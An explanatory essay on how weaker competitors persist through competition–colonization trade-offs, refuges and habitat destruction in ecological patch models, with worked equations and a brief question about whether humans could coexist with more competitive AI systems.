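# Competition–colonization trade-offs and spatial refuges: how weaker competitors persist, and whether humans could beside a stronger AI

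## Competitive exclusion and the ways space can prevent it

Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that two species that live in the same place and make their living in the same way cannot both last there, because one will breed a little faster and eventually replace the other. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". His conditions are that the two populations do not interbreed, they occupy the same ecological niche (roughly, the same role with the same needs), they share a territory, and one multiplies at least slightly faster. Hardin thought the last condition hardly worth stating, since no two real rates are exactly equal.

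Forests, grasslands and rocky shores nevertheless hold many more species than they seem to have niches. Aguirre, Capitán and Alonso (2026), in *Coexistence Coalitions in Propagule Disperser Quasi-Communities*, sort the usual explanations into trade-offs between competing and colonizing, habitats that vary in space or time, and neutrality, the idea that species are so evenly matched that their numbers merely drift at random. Neutrality can't explain how a species persists if it loses whenever it meets its rival, but trade-offs and varied habitats might, and both can work through space.

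### One tube, one winner

Many ecologists name the principle after the Soviet biologist G. F. Gause. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he reported growing two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that eat bacteria, in small glass tubes. He put twenty of the larger species, *P. caudatum*, and twenty of the smaller, *P. aurelia*, into five cubic centimetres of salt solution with a measured dose of bacteria. Each day he spun the animals to the bottom in a centrifuge and replaced the old liquid with fresh food. He also took out a tenth of the culture daily, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. The experiments ran for 25 days.

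When kept alone, each species multiplied and then levelled off. When the two were kept together, both grew for about eight days, until they were eating all the available food. *P. aurelia* then kept increasing while *P. caudatum* declined. In Gause's further experiments, one species always displaced the other entirely.

Gause could explain fairly precisely why *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum*. In a repeat with fewer bacteria as food, *P. aurelia* alone reached a volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone only 64, so a unit of *P. caudatum* used about 1.64 times as much food. By the fifth day the mixed tube held roughly 25 units of *P. caudatum* and 65 of *P. aurelia*. That is equivalent to 25 × 1.64 + 65 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, about as much as the food could support. From then on, there was room for growth only because Gause removed a tenth of the animals each day. *P. aurelia*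 had a potential growth rate of 1.12 a day, against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*, so each day it replaced its own losses and took a little of its rival's share.

The ecologist David Tilman later generalized this kind of outcome as the R* rule. Under this rule, when several species compete for one resource, the species that can persist on the lowest level of it will outcompete the rest (Simha, 2022). It can draw the resource down to a level on which the others starve.

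Here, two competitors are unequal when one reliably wins if both meet in the same ordinary place. The winner is the superior competitor and the loser the inferior one. These labels apply to a pair of species under given conditions and can change with the conditions. In Gause's tubes, waste products from a bacterium held *P. caudatum* back. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* increased faster, but *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste products in general better, so either could win, depending on which ability mattered more. In Thomas Park's long series of experiments with two species of flour beetle, which Hardin reviews, one species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one.

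The principle has had critics from the start. If two similar species persist together, a defender can always say that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed, and Hardin conceded that no observation could refute the principle taken alone. He defended it as part of a larger theory, to be judged by how well the whole theory predicts. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a note published in the same journal a few months later, called it a "trite maxim" that might lead ecologists to neglect evidence. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) showed that earlier proofs had all assumed that growth rates increase linearly with resources. Without that assumption, they built a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources. These criticisms don't change the result that *P. aurelia* excluded *P. caudatum*, but they do mean that exclusion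 is best treated as what to expect in a uniform, closed place, and as a reason to look for the mechanism wherever an apparent loser persists.

Species can coexist by competing less. According to the textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, in a single tube because *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast cells and *P. caudatum* mainly on floating bacteria. Persistence is harder to explain for a species that gets no such relief from competition and loses in every tube where it meets its competitor.

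### Many patches

Suppose there are a thousand tubes, that accidents occasionally empty one, and that a technician's pipette carries a few animals from tube to tube. *P. aurelia* still wins wherever the two species meet, but at any moment some tubes will not contain it because it has died out there and not yet returned. The weaker competitor can live in those tubes for a while. Whether it persists across the tubes as a whole depends on how quickly tubes empty and how quickly each species reaches the empty ones.

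In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins wrote down the simplest model of such a landscape, for one species. He called the whole "a population of populations", a phrase that Gotelli and Kelley (1993), in *A General Model of Metapopulation Dynamics*, quote, and ecologists now use his word metapopulation. The landscape consists of patches, each of them a site that holds one local population. Aguirre and colleagues point out that the same equation also describes a single meadow divided into spots with room for one plant each. Three quantities describe the species:

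- p, its occupancy, is the share of all patches that it holds.
- c, its colonization rate, is the rate at which an occupied patch sends out propagules (seeds, larvae, emigrants) able to found new occupied patches.
- m, its local extinction rate, is the rate at which an occupied patch falls empty through death or disturbance.

Occupied patches together send out propagules at the rate cp. These land at random, so a fraction 1 − p of them reach empty patches and found new populations, while the rest land where the species already lives and change nothing. Meanwhile occupied patches fall empty at the total rate mp. Hence

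dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − mp.

Occupancy stops changing when gains equal losses. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing by p gives c(1 − p) = m, so the equilibrium is

p* = 1 − m/c.

This is positive only if c exceeds m. Amarasekare (1998), in *Allee Effects in Metapopulation Dynamics*, notes that the equilibrium is then globally stable, meaning that the species approaches it from any starting occupancy above zero. (Letters vary between papers. Amarasekare writes m for colonization and e for extinction, so her formula reads 1 − e/m.)

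If the colonization rate c is 0.2 per year and the local extinction rate m is 0.1 per year, then p* = 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the species settles in half of all patches. Each year it colonizes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of the landscape and disappears from 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so its share stays constant even as the patches it occupies change. Starting from 1% of patches, it takes about sixty years to reach 45%. If c halves to 0.1, the equilibrium falls to zero, even though conditions inside occupied patches are no worse.

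The empty half of the landscape matters for coexistence. Those patches are good habitat, and the species has no competitor in this model, but it leaves them unused because it cannot reach vacant patches fast enough. As long as m is above zero, p* stays below 1, so a superior competitor that follows these rules always leaves some patches empty.

The model ignores how many individuals a patch holds and how far apart patches lie. It also treats the landscape as closed, so that every colonist comes from an occupied patch within it, and it leaves out the rescue effect, in which newcomers prop up a failing local population. Gotelli and Kelley tested a more general version on three fish species at ten stations along the Cimarron River in Oklahoma. They found no significant link between the share of stations a species occupied and its chance of colonizing a new one. The records better fitted a model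 in which colonists arrive at a constant rate i, regardless of occupancy. The equilibrium is then i/(i + m), which never reaches zero. Such a species persists because colonists keep arriving from outside, so its presence is little evidence that it could support itself.

Ecologists therefore usually test for coexistence by checking whether each species can increase when rare, not just whether both are present. They reduce one species to very low numbers, let its competitor settle at equilibrium, and see whether the rare species increases, then repeat the test with the roles swapped. Coexistence is stable if each species passes, and *The Invasion Criterion*, a review article, states this as a requirement for every member of a community. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* similarly measures stability by the long-term rate at which species recover from low density. In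 the Levins model of a single species, almost every propagule finds an empty patch when p is close to zero, so occupancy grows at the rate c − m. In Gause's tubes only *P. aurelia* would pass, since a few *P. caudatum* added to a tube full of *P. aurelia* would dwindle.

### Three ways for a loser to persist

An inferior competitor can persist by spreading faster than the superior one. Chickweed soon appears in a newly dug garden bed, and by the time the slower perennials that will eventually smother it arrive, its seeds are in another bed. Levine and Rees (2002) explain in *Coexistence and Relative Abundance in Annual Plant Assemblages* that poor colonization confines the better competitors to a fraction of the available habitat, leaving space for species that compete badly but colonize well. This can work even if all the patches are identical, because the inferior species uses vacant patches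 before the superior one reaches them. The two-species version of Levins's model shows how much faster the inferior species must spread.

A refuge is habitat where the inferior competitor can live and the superior one is absent, so the inferior competitor does not have to be faster to persist there. Moss can grow on the shaded stones of a garden wall, for example, because lawn grass cannot root there. Gause created a refuge from a predator rather than a competitor. He left a layer of oat sediment in some tubes, where *Paramecium* could shelter from *Didinium*, a single-celled predator that otherwise ate them all. In some of these tubes *Didinium* starved and *Paramecium* multiplied again, but in others the *Paramecium* left the sediment or hid poorly and were all eaten. A refuge population of only a few individuals is vulnerable to such accidents.

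The remaining route to coexistence is for species to do relatively well in different places. The species still meet in those places, whereas a refuge keeps the stronger competitor out. In a lawn sown throughout with two grasses, for example, one might grow strongly in the sun and the other cope better with the shade of a tree. Both grow everywhere, but the sun-loving grass is thin under the tree, so the shade-tolerant grass suffers less from competition there. If each species faces the most competition in the places that suit it best, a rare species can benefit from having its good places to itself. Ecologists call this the spatial storage effect. Levine and Rees modelled a similar contrast in their plants. In one set of simulations, every species could live in half the habitat, while the rest contained stressful ground that the better competitors could not tolerate. In the other, every species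 could live everywhere and each was the best competitor somewhere.

These mechanisms can operate together, and the inferior species may need more than one of them to persist. Each can make a rare species increase. A species that is slowly dying out does not recover when rare, but over a human lifetime it can look much the same as one that will persist.

Hardin illustrated slow exclusion with a savings bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their joint funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to their holdings. The depositor earning 2.01% eventually ends up with everything, but an even split would take about 47,000 years to become 99 to 1 and would barely change in a century. Chesson distinguishes equalizing mechanisms from stabilizing ones. Equalizing mechanisms shrink the average difference in fitness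 between species, which slows exclusion in a case like the bank's. Stabilizing mechanisms make each species limit its own growth more than the other's, and stable coexistence requires them.

Space can also prolong a decline. The earlier species with c = 0.2 and m = 0.1 occupies half the patches. If its colonization rate falls to 0.09, it is certain to disappear, because c is then below m. Yet under the equation it still occupies 5% of patches after about 97 years and 1% after about 230. A survey in the meantime would find breeding populations in many places. Ecologists call extinctions that past change has already made certain an extinction debt. Counting survivors cannot show whether a species is persisting or slowly going extinct. That requires knowing whether it would increase from low numbers with its competitor still present.

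Suppose AI systems came to outcompete people at whatever both try to do in the same place. Could people persist beside them by spreading faster, by holding places or roles that the AI systems cannot or do not enter, or by doing relatively well where those systems do badly? Would that coexistence last, or would it only delay people's exclusion?

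## The competition–colonization trade-off: the patch model step by step

Of the ways a weaker competitor can persist, spreading faster has the longest mathematical history, starting before Levins's patch model. In *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations* (1951), the British statistician J. G. Skellam considered two closely related annual plants in one field. He divided the field into cells, each with room for one plant. Every plant scatters its seeds at random and dies at the end of the season. If seeds of both species land in the same cell, the stronger species always takes it. Skellam worked out how many more seeds the weaker species must produce to survive.

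The stronger species grows as if the weaker one were not there. Suppose it fills a share p₁ of the cells each year. A seed of the weaker species can grow only in the remaining 1 − p₁, so while that species is rare, each of its plants has to drop more than 1/(1 − p₁) viable seeds on suitable ground just to replace itself. If the stronger species fills 90% of the cells, that means more than ten seeds. The stronger species keeps its 90% with about 2.6 per plant. The weaker species must therefore be about 3.9 times as prolific. In general, the ratio of seed outputs has to exceed

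p₁ / [−(1 − p₁) ln(1 − p₁)].

The critical ratio is only 1.12 when the stronger species fills 20% of the cells, but it rises to 2.49 at 80% and 21.5 at 99%. Holding a decent share of the field takes more seeds than survival does. When the stronger species fills 50% of the cells, the weaker one needs 1.44 times as many seeds to persist and 2.9 times as many to fill 40% of the cells. Skellam added that a very small population needs some margin above the critical ratio, because chance alone can wipe it out.

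Skellam also compared two habitats, one ten times as suitable as the other. The stronger species set 400 seeds per plant and the weaker one 2,000. In the rich habitat the stronger species filled 98% of the cells. The weaker species died out there because it set only five times as many seeds as the stronger one and would have needed 12.7 times as many to survive. In the poor habitat the stronger species could not replace itself even when alone, and the weaker one settled at about 80% of the cells. The poor habitat is thus a refuge, and Skellam's example combines two of the three mechanisms. In *An extension of some classic results on species competition in structured habitats*, del Faro Odi and Torres (2005) added a habitat of intermediate quality. Both species lived in it, the stronger in roughly two fifths of the cells and the weaker in three fifths.

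Twenty years after Skellam's work, Levins and Culver (1971) added competition to Levins's patch model in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*. They wanted to understand how species that hardly ever meet could compete. Predatory ant species in Colorado were all rare, yet they shared small-scale habitats less than expected, as though they had been competing. In the model, two species can live in the same patch, but each raises the other's local extinction rate there or lowers its success in colonizing. Even so, the two may coexist across a landscape of identical patches.

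They found that rare species can exclude each other too. A newcomer that would hold 1% of patches on its own cannot establish itself alongside a resident that already holds 1% if sharing a patch with the resident roughly doubles the newcomer's local extinction rate. The newcomer would meet the resident in only one patch in a hundred, but a species that can hold only 1% of patches has a colonization rate barely above its local extinction rate, so a slight extra loss is enough to make it decline. If competition reduces colonization instead, the resident can keep the newcomer out only by blocking it completely in the patches they would share.

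In 1972 Horn and MacArthur extended the patch approach to landscapes with more than one kind of patch. In 1980 Alan Hastings analysed a harsher form of competition than the one in Levins and Culver's model. In his version the two species never share a patch, and the superior competitor immediately displaces the inferior one from any patch it reaches. David Tilman extended Hastings's model to any number of species in 1994.

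### The two-species equations

The textbook chapter *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage* sets out Hastings's two-species model. With species 1 as the superior competitor, the equations are

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − m₁p₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − m₂p₂ − c₁p₁p₂.

Species 1 follows Levins's equation unchanged. Its propagules succeed in every patch it does not already hold, whether empty or occupied by species 2. Species 2 has no effect on species 1, so p₂ does not appear in the equation.

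Species 2 has one source of gains and two kinds of loss:

- c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) is colonization. Its patches together send out propagules at the rate c₂p₂, and these succeed only where neither species lives. Propagules that land on species 1 die, and those that land on species 2 change nothing.
- m₂p₂ is local extinction, as in the one-species model.
- c₁p₁p₂ is displacement. Species 1 sends out propagules at the rate c₁p₁, a fraction p₂ of them land in patches of species 2, and each of these takes its patch.

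Species 1 settles at p₁* = 1 − m₁/c₁, as it would alone. To see whether species 2 can persist beside it, apply the test of growth when rare. With p₂ close to zero, the growth rate of species 2 is

c₂(1 − p₁*) − m₂ − c₁p₁*.

Now suppose that both species have the same local extinction rate m, as they would if storms or fires emptied patches regardless of who lived there. At its equilibrium, species 1 satisfies m = c₁(1 − p₁*). The two losses of species 2 then add up to c₁(1 − p₁*) + c₁p₁*, which is simply c₁. Species 2 therefore increases when rare if c₂(1 − p₁*) is greater than c₁, or

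c₂/c₁ > 1/(1 − p₁*).

The inferior competitor's colonization advantage, c₂/c₁, must exceed one divided by the share of space that the superior competitor leaves empty. Since 1 − p₁* equals m/c₁, this condition is equivalent to c₂ > c₁²/m. Species 1 can always increase when rare, because it then grows at the rate c₁ − m regardless of how abundant species 2 is. So if the inequality holds, coexistence is stable.

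Take the species from the previous section, with m = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.2 per year, which settles in 50% of patches. A species that loses to it everywhere needs c₂ above 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4, twice the winner's rate. If c₂ is 0.8, its equilibrium is

p₂* = m/c₁ − c₁/c₂ = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Species 1 holds 50% of the landscape, species 2 holds 25% and the other 25% is empty. Each year species 2 colonizes 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 5% of the landscape and loses 2.5% to local extinction and 2.5% to displacement. If it started from a few patches, it would at first double about every three and a half years.

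If c₂ were 0.3 instead, species 2 would spread 50% faster than species 1. Alone, it would hold two thirds of the landscape, more than species 1 can. Beside species 1, it would shrink by about 5% a year, halving every 14 years until it was gone. Spreading faster is therefore not enough for the weaker species to persist. A field ecologist who measured this 50% advantage would have found a trade-off, but one too small to keep both species there.

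### How much faster the loser must spread

The required advantage rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the winner fills more of the landscape. The table compares it with the seed advantage Skellam calculated for annual plants.

| Share held by the superior competitor | Colonization advantage needed, patch model | Seed advantage needed, annual plants |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.12 |
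| 50% | 2 | 1.44 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.49 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.91 |
| 99% | 100 | 21.5 |

The patch model is harsher on the weaker competitor than Skellam's model because species 2 can lose a patch at any moment. In Skellam's field, a weaker seedling alone in a cell keeps it until it has set seed. In the patch model, if species 1 occupies 90% of patches at equilibrium and m = 0.1, then c₁ = 1, so species 2 loses each of its patches to displacement at a rate of 0.9 per year and to local extinction at a rate of only 0.1.

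For the same reason, a lower local extinction rate is a poor substitute for faster colonization. Suppose species 2 never suffers local extinction (m₂ = 0) and loses patches only to species 1. The colonization advantage it needs falls from 1/(1 − p₁*) to p₁*/(1 − p₁*). If species 1 occupies 50% of patches, this helps a lot, because species 2 has to spread only slightly faster than species 1 rather than twice as fast. If species 1 occupies 90%, the requirement falls only from ten times as fast to nine.

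How common species 2 can be follows from its equation at equilibrium. With equal m, gains balance losses when c₂(1 − p₁* − p₂*) = c₁, so

c₂/c₁ = 1/(1 − p₁* − p₂*).

Species 2's colonization advantage has to equal one over the share of patches that neither species occupies. In the running example that is 1/0.25 = 4. To hold 5% of the landscape when species 1 holds 90%, species 2 would have to spread 20 times as fast as species 1, twice the advantage it needs to persist.

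*Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage* gives a rough worked example based on abandoned farm fields, where perennials replace the annual weeds that arrive first. At equilibrium, perennials hold 95% of the space, annuals hold 4%, and 1% is empty. If the perennials' colonization rate is 0.9, which is a guess, the annuals' rate must be about 90, a hundred times higher. The calculation gives both the same m, which the chapter calls "ridiculous" because annuals die every year. It keeps the calculation valid by taking m to mean a species' failure to replace itself on a spot. A weed can plausibly produce a hundred times as many successful seedlings as a maple, but a difference that large is much harder to imagine between two species with similar bodies and habits.

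Disturbance can change the balance even when the species themselves stay the same. With c₁ still at 0.2 and c₂ at 0.8, if m rises from 0.1 to 0.15 for both, species 1 falls from 50% of patches to 25% and species 2 rises from 25% to 50%. At m = 0.2, species 1 disappears and species 2 holds 75%. If the landscape becomes calmer and m falls to 0.05, species 1 spreads to 75% and species 2 dies out, although it still spreads four times as fast. Species 2 depends on patches that species 1 has left empty, and there are fewer of them when species 1's patches last longer.

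When the two species have different local extinction rates, the condition becomes c₂ > c₁(c₁ + m₂ − m₁)/m₁. Because m₁ is in the denominator, the weaker species has difficulty persisting beside a stronger one that rarely dies out in a patch, even if the weaker species itself rarely dies out.

### Many species and their niche shadows

Tilman extended the model to explain field observations from Cedar Creek, Minnesota. On the poor, sandy soils there, he and his colleagues found that prairie plants competed strongly only for soil nitrogen. Under the R* rule, the best competitors, big and little bluestem, should have driven out all the other species. Bluestem did dominate the plots, but the undisturbed plots were the most diverse. Weaker competitors also reached abandoned fields sooner. A trade-off between competing and colonizing would account for both observations.

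Rank the species from the best competitor, species 1, to the worst. Tilman's equation for species i is

dpᵢ/dt = cᵢpᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − mpᵢ − (c₁p₁ + … + cᵢ₋₁pᵢ₋₁)pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the share of patches held by species 1 to i together. Propagules of species i succeed in patches that are empty or hold a worse competitor. The bracket adds up the propagules of all the better competitors, any of which can displace species i. No species feels the presence of those below it, so one can solve the equations from the top down. One finds p₁*, inserts it into the equation for species 2, and carries on, setting a species to zero whenever its occupancy comes out negative.

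Each persisting species excludes some range of worse competitors. Species 1 in the running example has c₁ = 0.2, and nothing below it can persist without a rate above 0.4. So species 1 keeps out every worse competitor whose colonization rate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Ecologists call this range its niche shadow. The end of the shadow of species i is at

Lᵢ = cᵢ²/Lᵢ₋₁, with L₀ = m.

If species 2 has c₂ = 0.8, its shadow reaches to 0.64/0.4 = 1.6, so a third species would need a colonization rate above that. If c₂ is 0.5, just past the end of the first shadow, species 2 holds only 10% of patches and its own shadow ends at 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. A species whose rate is only just above the threshold is scarce, so it does little to raise the threshold for the next. The same thresholds can be calculated from the empty space alone, since Lᵢ is also m/(1 − Pᵢ)². If the better competitors together leave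 a tenth of the landscape empty, a weaker newcomer needs a colonization rate above 100m. If they leave a hundredth, it needs a rate above 10,000m.

In the model, a weaker competitor can always persist if it colonizes fast enough, so in principle any number of species can coexist. Buttel, Durrett and Levin (2002), in *Competition and Species Packing in Patchy Environments*, treat this as an artefact of assuming infinitely many patches, a perfect competitive hierarchy, unchanging rates and instantaneous takeover. Adler and Mosquera (2000) blame the model's oversimplified version of direct competition.

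Buttel and colleagues tested how a finite number of patches limits the number of species. They used a variant, introduced by Robert May and Martin Nowak, in which all species colonize equally fast and the worse competitors live longer. Because no species can hold less than one patch, N patches support at most about 20 log₁₀ N species. One hectare at Cedar Creek has about 200 plant species. Divided into squares of one centimetre, it has 10⁸ patches, which gives a limit of 160. This is close to the real count, but the size of the squares is a free choice. The formula also fails at larger scales. North America has about a billion times the area, for which the formula gives only about twice as many species, but it actually has about a hundred times as many.

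Simulations of individual plants gave a more realistic relation between species and area. On a grid of 160,000 sites, with about one new immigrant per generation, roughly 45 species persisted if offspring could land anywhere. When offspring could land only on neighbouring sites, about 100 or 120 persisted, depending on how close those sites had to be. Species that scatter their offspring close by end up in separate clumps and compete less with each other. A weak competitor therefore does better against a rival that spreads outwards from where it already is than against one that can reach every patch equally easily.

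### Half of a random pool

Coexistence in the model requires well-spaced colonization rates, which had seemed a serious weakness because the chance that a large set of species drawn at random would all coexist is tiny. Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024), in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*, asked how many species from such a set would persist. They drew colonization rates at random, ranked the species so that the slowest colonizer was always the best competitor, and computed the equilibrium.

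About half of the species persisted, whether the pool held a few species or more than a thousand, and under several quite different distributions of colonization rates, including some with an upper limit. The best competitor always persists. In a large pool, the number of survivors among the others follows almost the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, with one toss per species. By that rule, a pool of ten species has about a one in 500 chance that all of them coexist, and the same chance that only the best competitor is left.

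In a crowded pool, the shadow of a persisting species is about as long as the gap between its own colonization rate and the threshold it had to clear. The next species down falls within the shadow if the gap between its colonization rate and the survivor's is shorter than that. Because the rates are random, the next gap is as likely to be shorter as longer. On average, each survivor therefore excludes one other species, which explains the figure of one half.

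Survivors are therefore more evenly spaced than a random sample would be. A species is in the most danger when its colonization rate closely matches that of a slightly better competitor. Miller and colleagues found that good and bad competitors were equally likely to persist, apart from small deviations at the two ends of the hierarchy. Among the survivors, the better competitors tended to hold more patches.

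They also let the species arrive one at a time. If species come from a fixed pool and can try again after failing, the community ends up with the same members as if all had arrived together. A species that fails early may succeed later, because the species that blocked it may itself disappear. If every arrival is instead a new species that gets a single chance, the number of species still grows without limit but only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in arrivals adds roughly the same number of species. Buttel and colleagues put that number at about 20 in May and Nowak's variant. How quickly species accumulate also depends on the distribution of rates. After 300 arrivals, communities drawn from a distribution with a long upper tail of very fast colonizers had nearly twice as many species as those drawn from one without them.

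This last scenario is worse for a weak competitor than the coin toss. A new arrival does not affect better competitors, but it may exclude worse ones, and new species keep arriving. Simulations of May and Nowak's variant suggest that a successful newcomer removes each worse competitor with a probability of about 11%. A species that can now grow when rare can still be excluded by a better competitor that arrives later with a colonization rate close to its own.

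All of these results assume a perfect trade-off. Miller and colleagues gave every worse competitor a higher colonization rate, so their pools contain no species that is bad at both competing and colonizing. Their work removes the objection that the mechanism needs an implausibly neat set of species, but only field and laboratory work can settle whether real species trade one ability for the other.

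### Any set of abundances will fit

It might seem easy to test the model by counting. Ecologists can measure occupancy more easily than colonization rates or competitive rank, and the model turns rates into occupancies. In *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025) ran the calculation backwards. They started with a set of observed occupancies, picked any competitive order they liked and solved for the colonization rates that would produce them. There is always a solution. With equal local extinction rates, it is

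cᵢ = m / [(1 − Pᵢ₋₁)(1 − Pᵢ)], with P₀ = 0.

(Hastings and colleagues write m for colonization and e for extinction, and set e to 1.)

Suppose a survey finds species A in 50% of patches and species B in 25%, with m = 0.1. If A is the superior competitor, the formula gives colonization rates of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8 for B, as in the running example. If B is the superior competitor, the rates are 0.1/0.75 = 0.13 for B and 0.1/(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.53 for A. Both sets of rates fit the survey perfectly, so the counts alone cannot show whether the best competitor is the most common species or the rarest. They also cannot show that a trade-off exists, since the formula would give rates even for species that coexist for some other reason.

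Hastings and colleagues argue that if no species can colonize faster than γ times the local extinction rate, the whole community must fill less than 1 − 1/√γ of the patches. This is wrong as a strict rule for total occupancy. In the running example, species 2 has a colonization rate of 8m, which would put the limit at about 65%, yet the two species fill 75%. The limit does hold for the combined occupancy of all species except the fastest colonizer, which could not persist unless the others left more than 1/√γ of the patches free. If the fastest colonizer is rare, the total will be close to the stated limit, as Hastings and colleagues note. With γ = 100, the better competitors must fill less than 90% of the landscape, and the total including the fastest colonizer must stay below 99%.

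That allows a limited test of the trade-off, but only with an independent estimate of how fast the best colonizer can spread. Without that estimate, a test has to measure colonization and competitive rank directly.

The backwards calculation also shows that adding a better competitor can leave more of the landscape empty. In the running example, species 2 would fill 87.5% of the landscape alone, but the two species together fill only 75%. This happens because species 1, a slow colonizer, replaces species 2, a fast one, in many patches.

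### Destroying part of the landscape

Disturbance empties patches, which any species can then recolonize. Destruction removes them for good, as when a car park replaces a meadow. Nee and May showed in 1992 that destruction can make the inferior competitor more common. Suppose a share D of all patches, chosen at random, becomes uninhabitable. Propagules that land there die, and the equations become

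dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − D − p₁) − m₁p₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − D − p₁ − p₂) − m₂p₂ − c₁p₁p₂.

Species 1 now settles at p₁* = 1 − D − m₁/c₁, so every percentage point of habitat destroyed costs it a full percentage point of occupancy. Species 2 also loses places to land, but it gains in two ways from the decline of species 1: more of the surviving patches are vacant, and it suffers less displacement. As long as species 1 is still present, the gains outweigh the loss. In the running example:

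| Share destroyed (D) | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 31.25% |
| 50% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

Species 1 disappears at D = 0.5 even though half of the landscape remains and those patches are unchanged. It never loses a contest, but too many of its propagules land on destroyed patches for its occupied patches to replace themselves before they fall empty. Beyond that point, further destruction only harms species 2, because its competitor is already gone.

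Setting p₁* to zero shows that the best competitor goes extinct when the share of patches destroyed reaches the share it held in the intact landscape, whether or not it occupied the destroyed patches. A dominant species that holds only a fifth of its habitat, as the most common plant in a diverse meadow might, cannot survive the random loss of a fifth of all patches.

Tilman, May, Lehman and colleagues (1994) extended the result to many species in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*. As destruction increases, species go extinct in order, from the best competitor to the worst. Each further loss of habitat causes more extinctions when the habitat is already badly fragmented. A five-species community from *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage* illustrates both points. The best competitor holds 20% of patches, and each of the others holds a fifth of the patches left by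 the species above it, so the occupancies are 20%, 16%, 12.8%, 10.2% and 8.2%. The best competitor goes extinct when destruction reaches 20%, and the others follow in order at about 49%, 67%, 79% and 87%. The gap between successive extinctions shrinks from 29 percentage points to 8.

The species in the middle do worse than this order suggests. As species 1 declines, species 2 becomes more common and takes patches from species 3. By the time 19% of the landscape is destroyed, the equilibrium occupancy of species 3 has dropped from 12.8% to below 1%. It recovers at higher levels of destruction, once species 2 starts to decline too. In a landscape with only a few hundred patches, species 3 might well die out before then.

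This happens slowly. If half the patches in the running example are destroyed at once, species 1 immediately drops from 50% of the original landscape to 25%. It still holds 5% after 80 years and takes about 480 years to fall to 1%. Tilman and colleagues described extinction debt for this setting. The species that looks safest, because it is common in every remaining fragment and beats every competitor there, can be certain to disappear.

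## What the trade-off assumes, and when it fails

In the patch model, a single propagule of the superior competitor immediately takes over any patch it reaches that the inferior one holds. Real seeds can rarely do this. An acorn that lands under a full-grown birch does not kill the birch. At best it comes up after the birch dies, along with other seedlings in the gap. The model also assumes that the inferior competitor does no harm to the superior one, and that every better competitor has a lower colonization rate. Ecologists have relaxed each of these assumptions, and found that the weaker species disappears in some cases and the stronger one in others.

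### When adults hold their ground

Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, distinguished displacement competition, which the patch model assumes, from replacement competition. Under replacement competition, adults are safe until they die, and seedlings compete only for the patches that dead adults leave. They argued that in this case the trade-off alone cannot produce coexistence.

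Both forms probably occur in nature. Kisdi and Geritz (2003) explain in *Competition–colonization trade-off between perennial plants* that displacement is plausible where plants compete for soil nutrients, because a seedling that can live on less may slowly starve an adult. When plants compete for light, though, a tall adult has the advantage over any seedling. Aguirre and colleagues consider displacement likely in some sea squirts and in the nutrient-poor grasslands Tilman studied, but negligible in tropical forests.

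Under replacement, each vacated patch can work like a lottery. Suppose seeds are so plentiful that every vacated patch receives a fair sample of all the seeds in the landscape. Each seed of species i counts as wᵢ tickets, where wᵢ is its competitive weight. Species i wins a patch with probability wᵢcᵢpᵢ/T, where T = w₁c₁p₁ + w₂c₂p₂ counts all the tickets. If patches across the landscape fall vacant at the rate V, then

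dpᵢ/dt = V wᵢcᵢpᵢ/T − mᵢpᵢ.

A species increases if its wᵢcᵢ/mᵢ exceeds T/V and declines if it is below T/V. Since T/V is the same for both species, they cannot both hold steady unless their values of wc/m are equal. The species with the larger wc/m ends up with every patch. Kisdi and Geritz credit this result to Chesson and Warner (1981).

In the running example, both species have m = 0.1, and their colonization rates are 0.2 and 0.8. Species 1 wins the lottery if one of its seeds is worth more than four of species 2's, and species 2 wins if that seed is worth less. Competing well and colonizing well both raise the same score, so neither gives a species its own niche.

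Scarce seeds can also prevent coexistence. In *An Empirical Model of Species Coexistence in a Spatially Structured Environment*, Yu, Wilson and Pierce (2001) modelled patches that fill as soon as one propagule arrives. The species with the larger c/m then excludes the other. In the running example, species 2 alone fills 87.5% of patches. For each patch it holds, a rare species 1 gains new patches at a rate of 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 and loses them at 0.1. Its seedlings would beat those of species 2, but the two never meet, so species 1 dies out.

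### What brings coexistence back

Kisdi and Geritz found room for coexistence between these extremes. They extended Skellam's annual plants to perennials whose adults are safe. Seeds land at random and in limited numbers, so some vacated patches receive no seed of the stronger species. Let m be the share of adults that die each year and c the number of viable seeds per plant per year. The share of patches open to seedlings is V = 1 − (1 − m₁)p₁ − (1 − m₂)p₂, and next year's occupancies are

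p₁ → (1 − m₁)p₁ + V(1 − e^(−c₁p₁))

p₂ → (1 − m₂)p₂ + V e^(−c₁p₁)(1 − e^(−c₂p₂)).

The factor e^(−c₁p₁) is the chance that a patch gets no seed of the stronger species. (Kisdi and Geritz use other letters, with c for competitive weight.)

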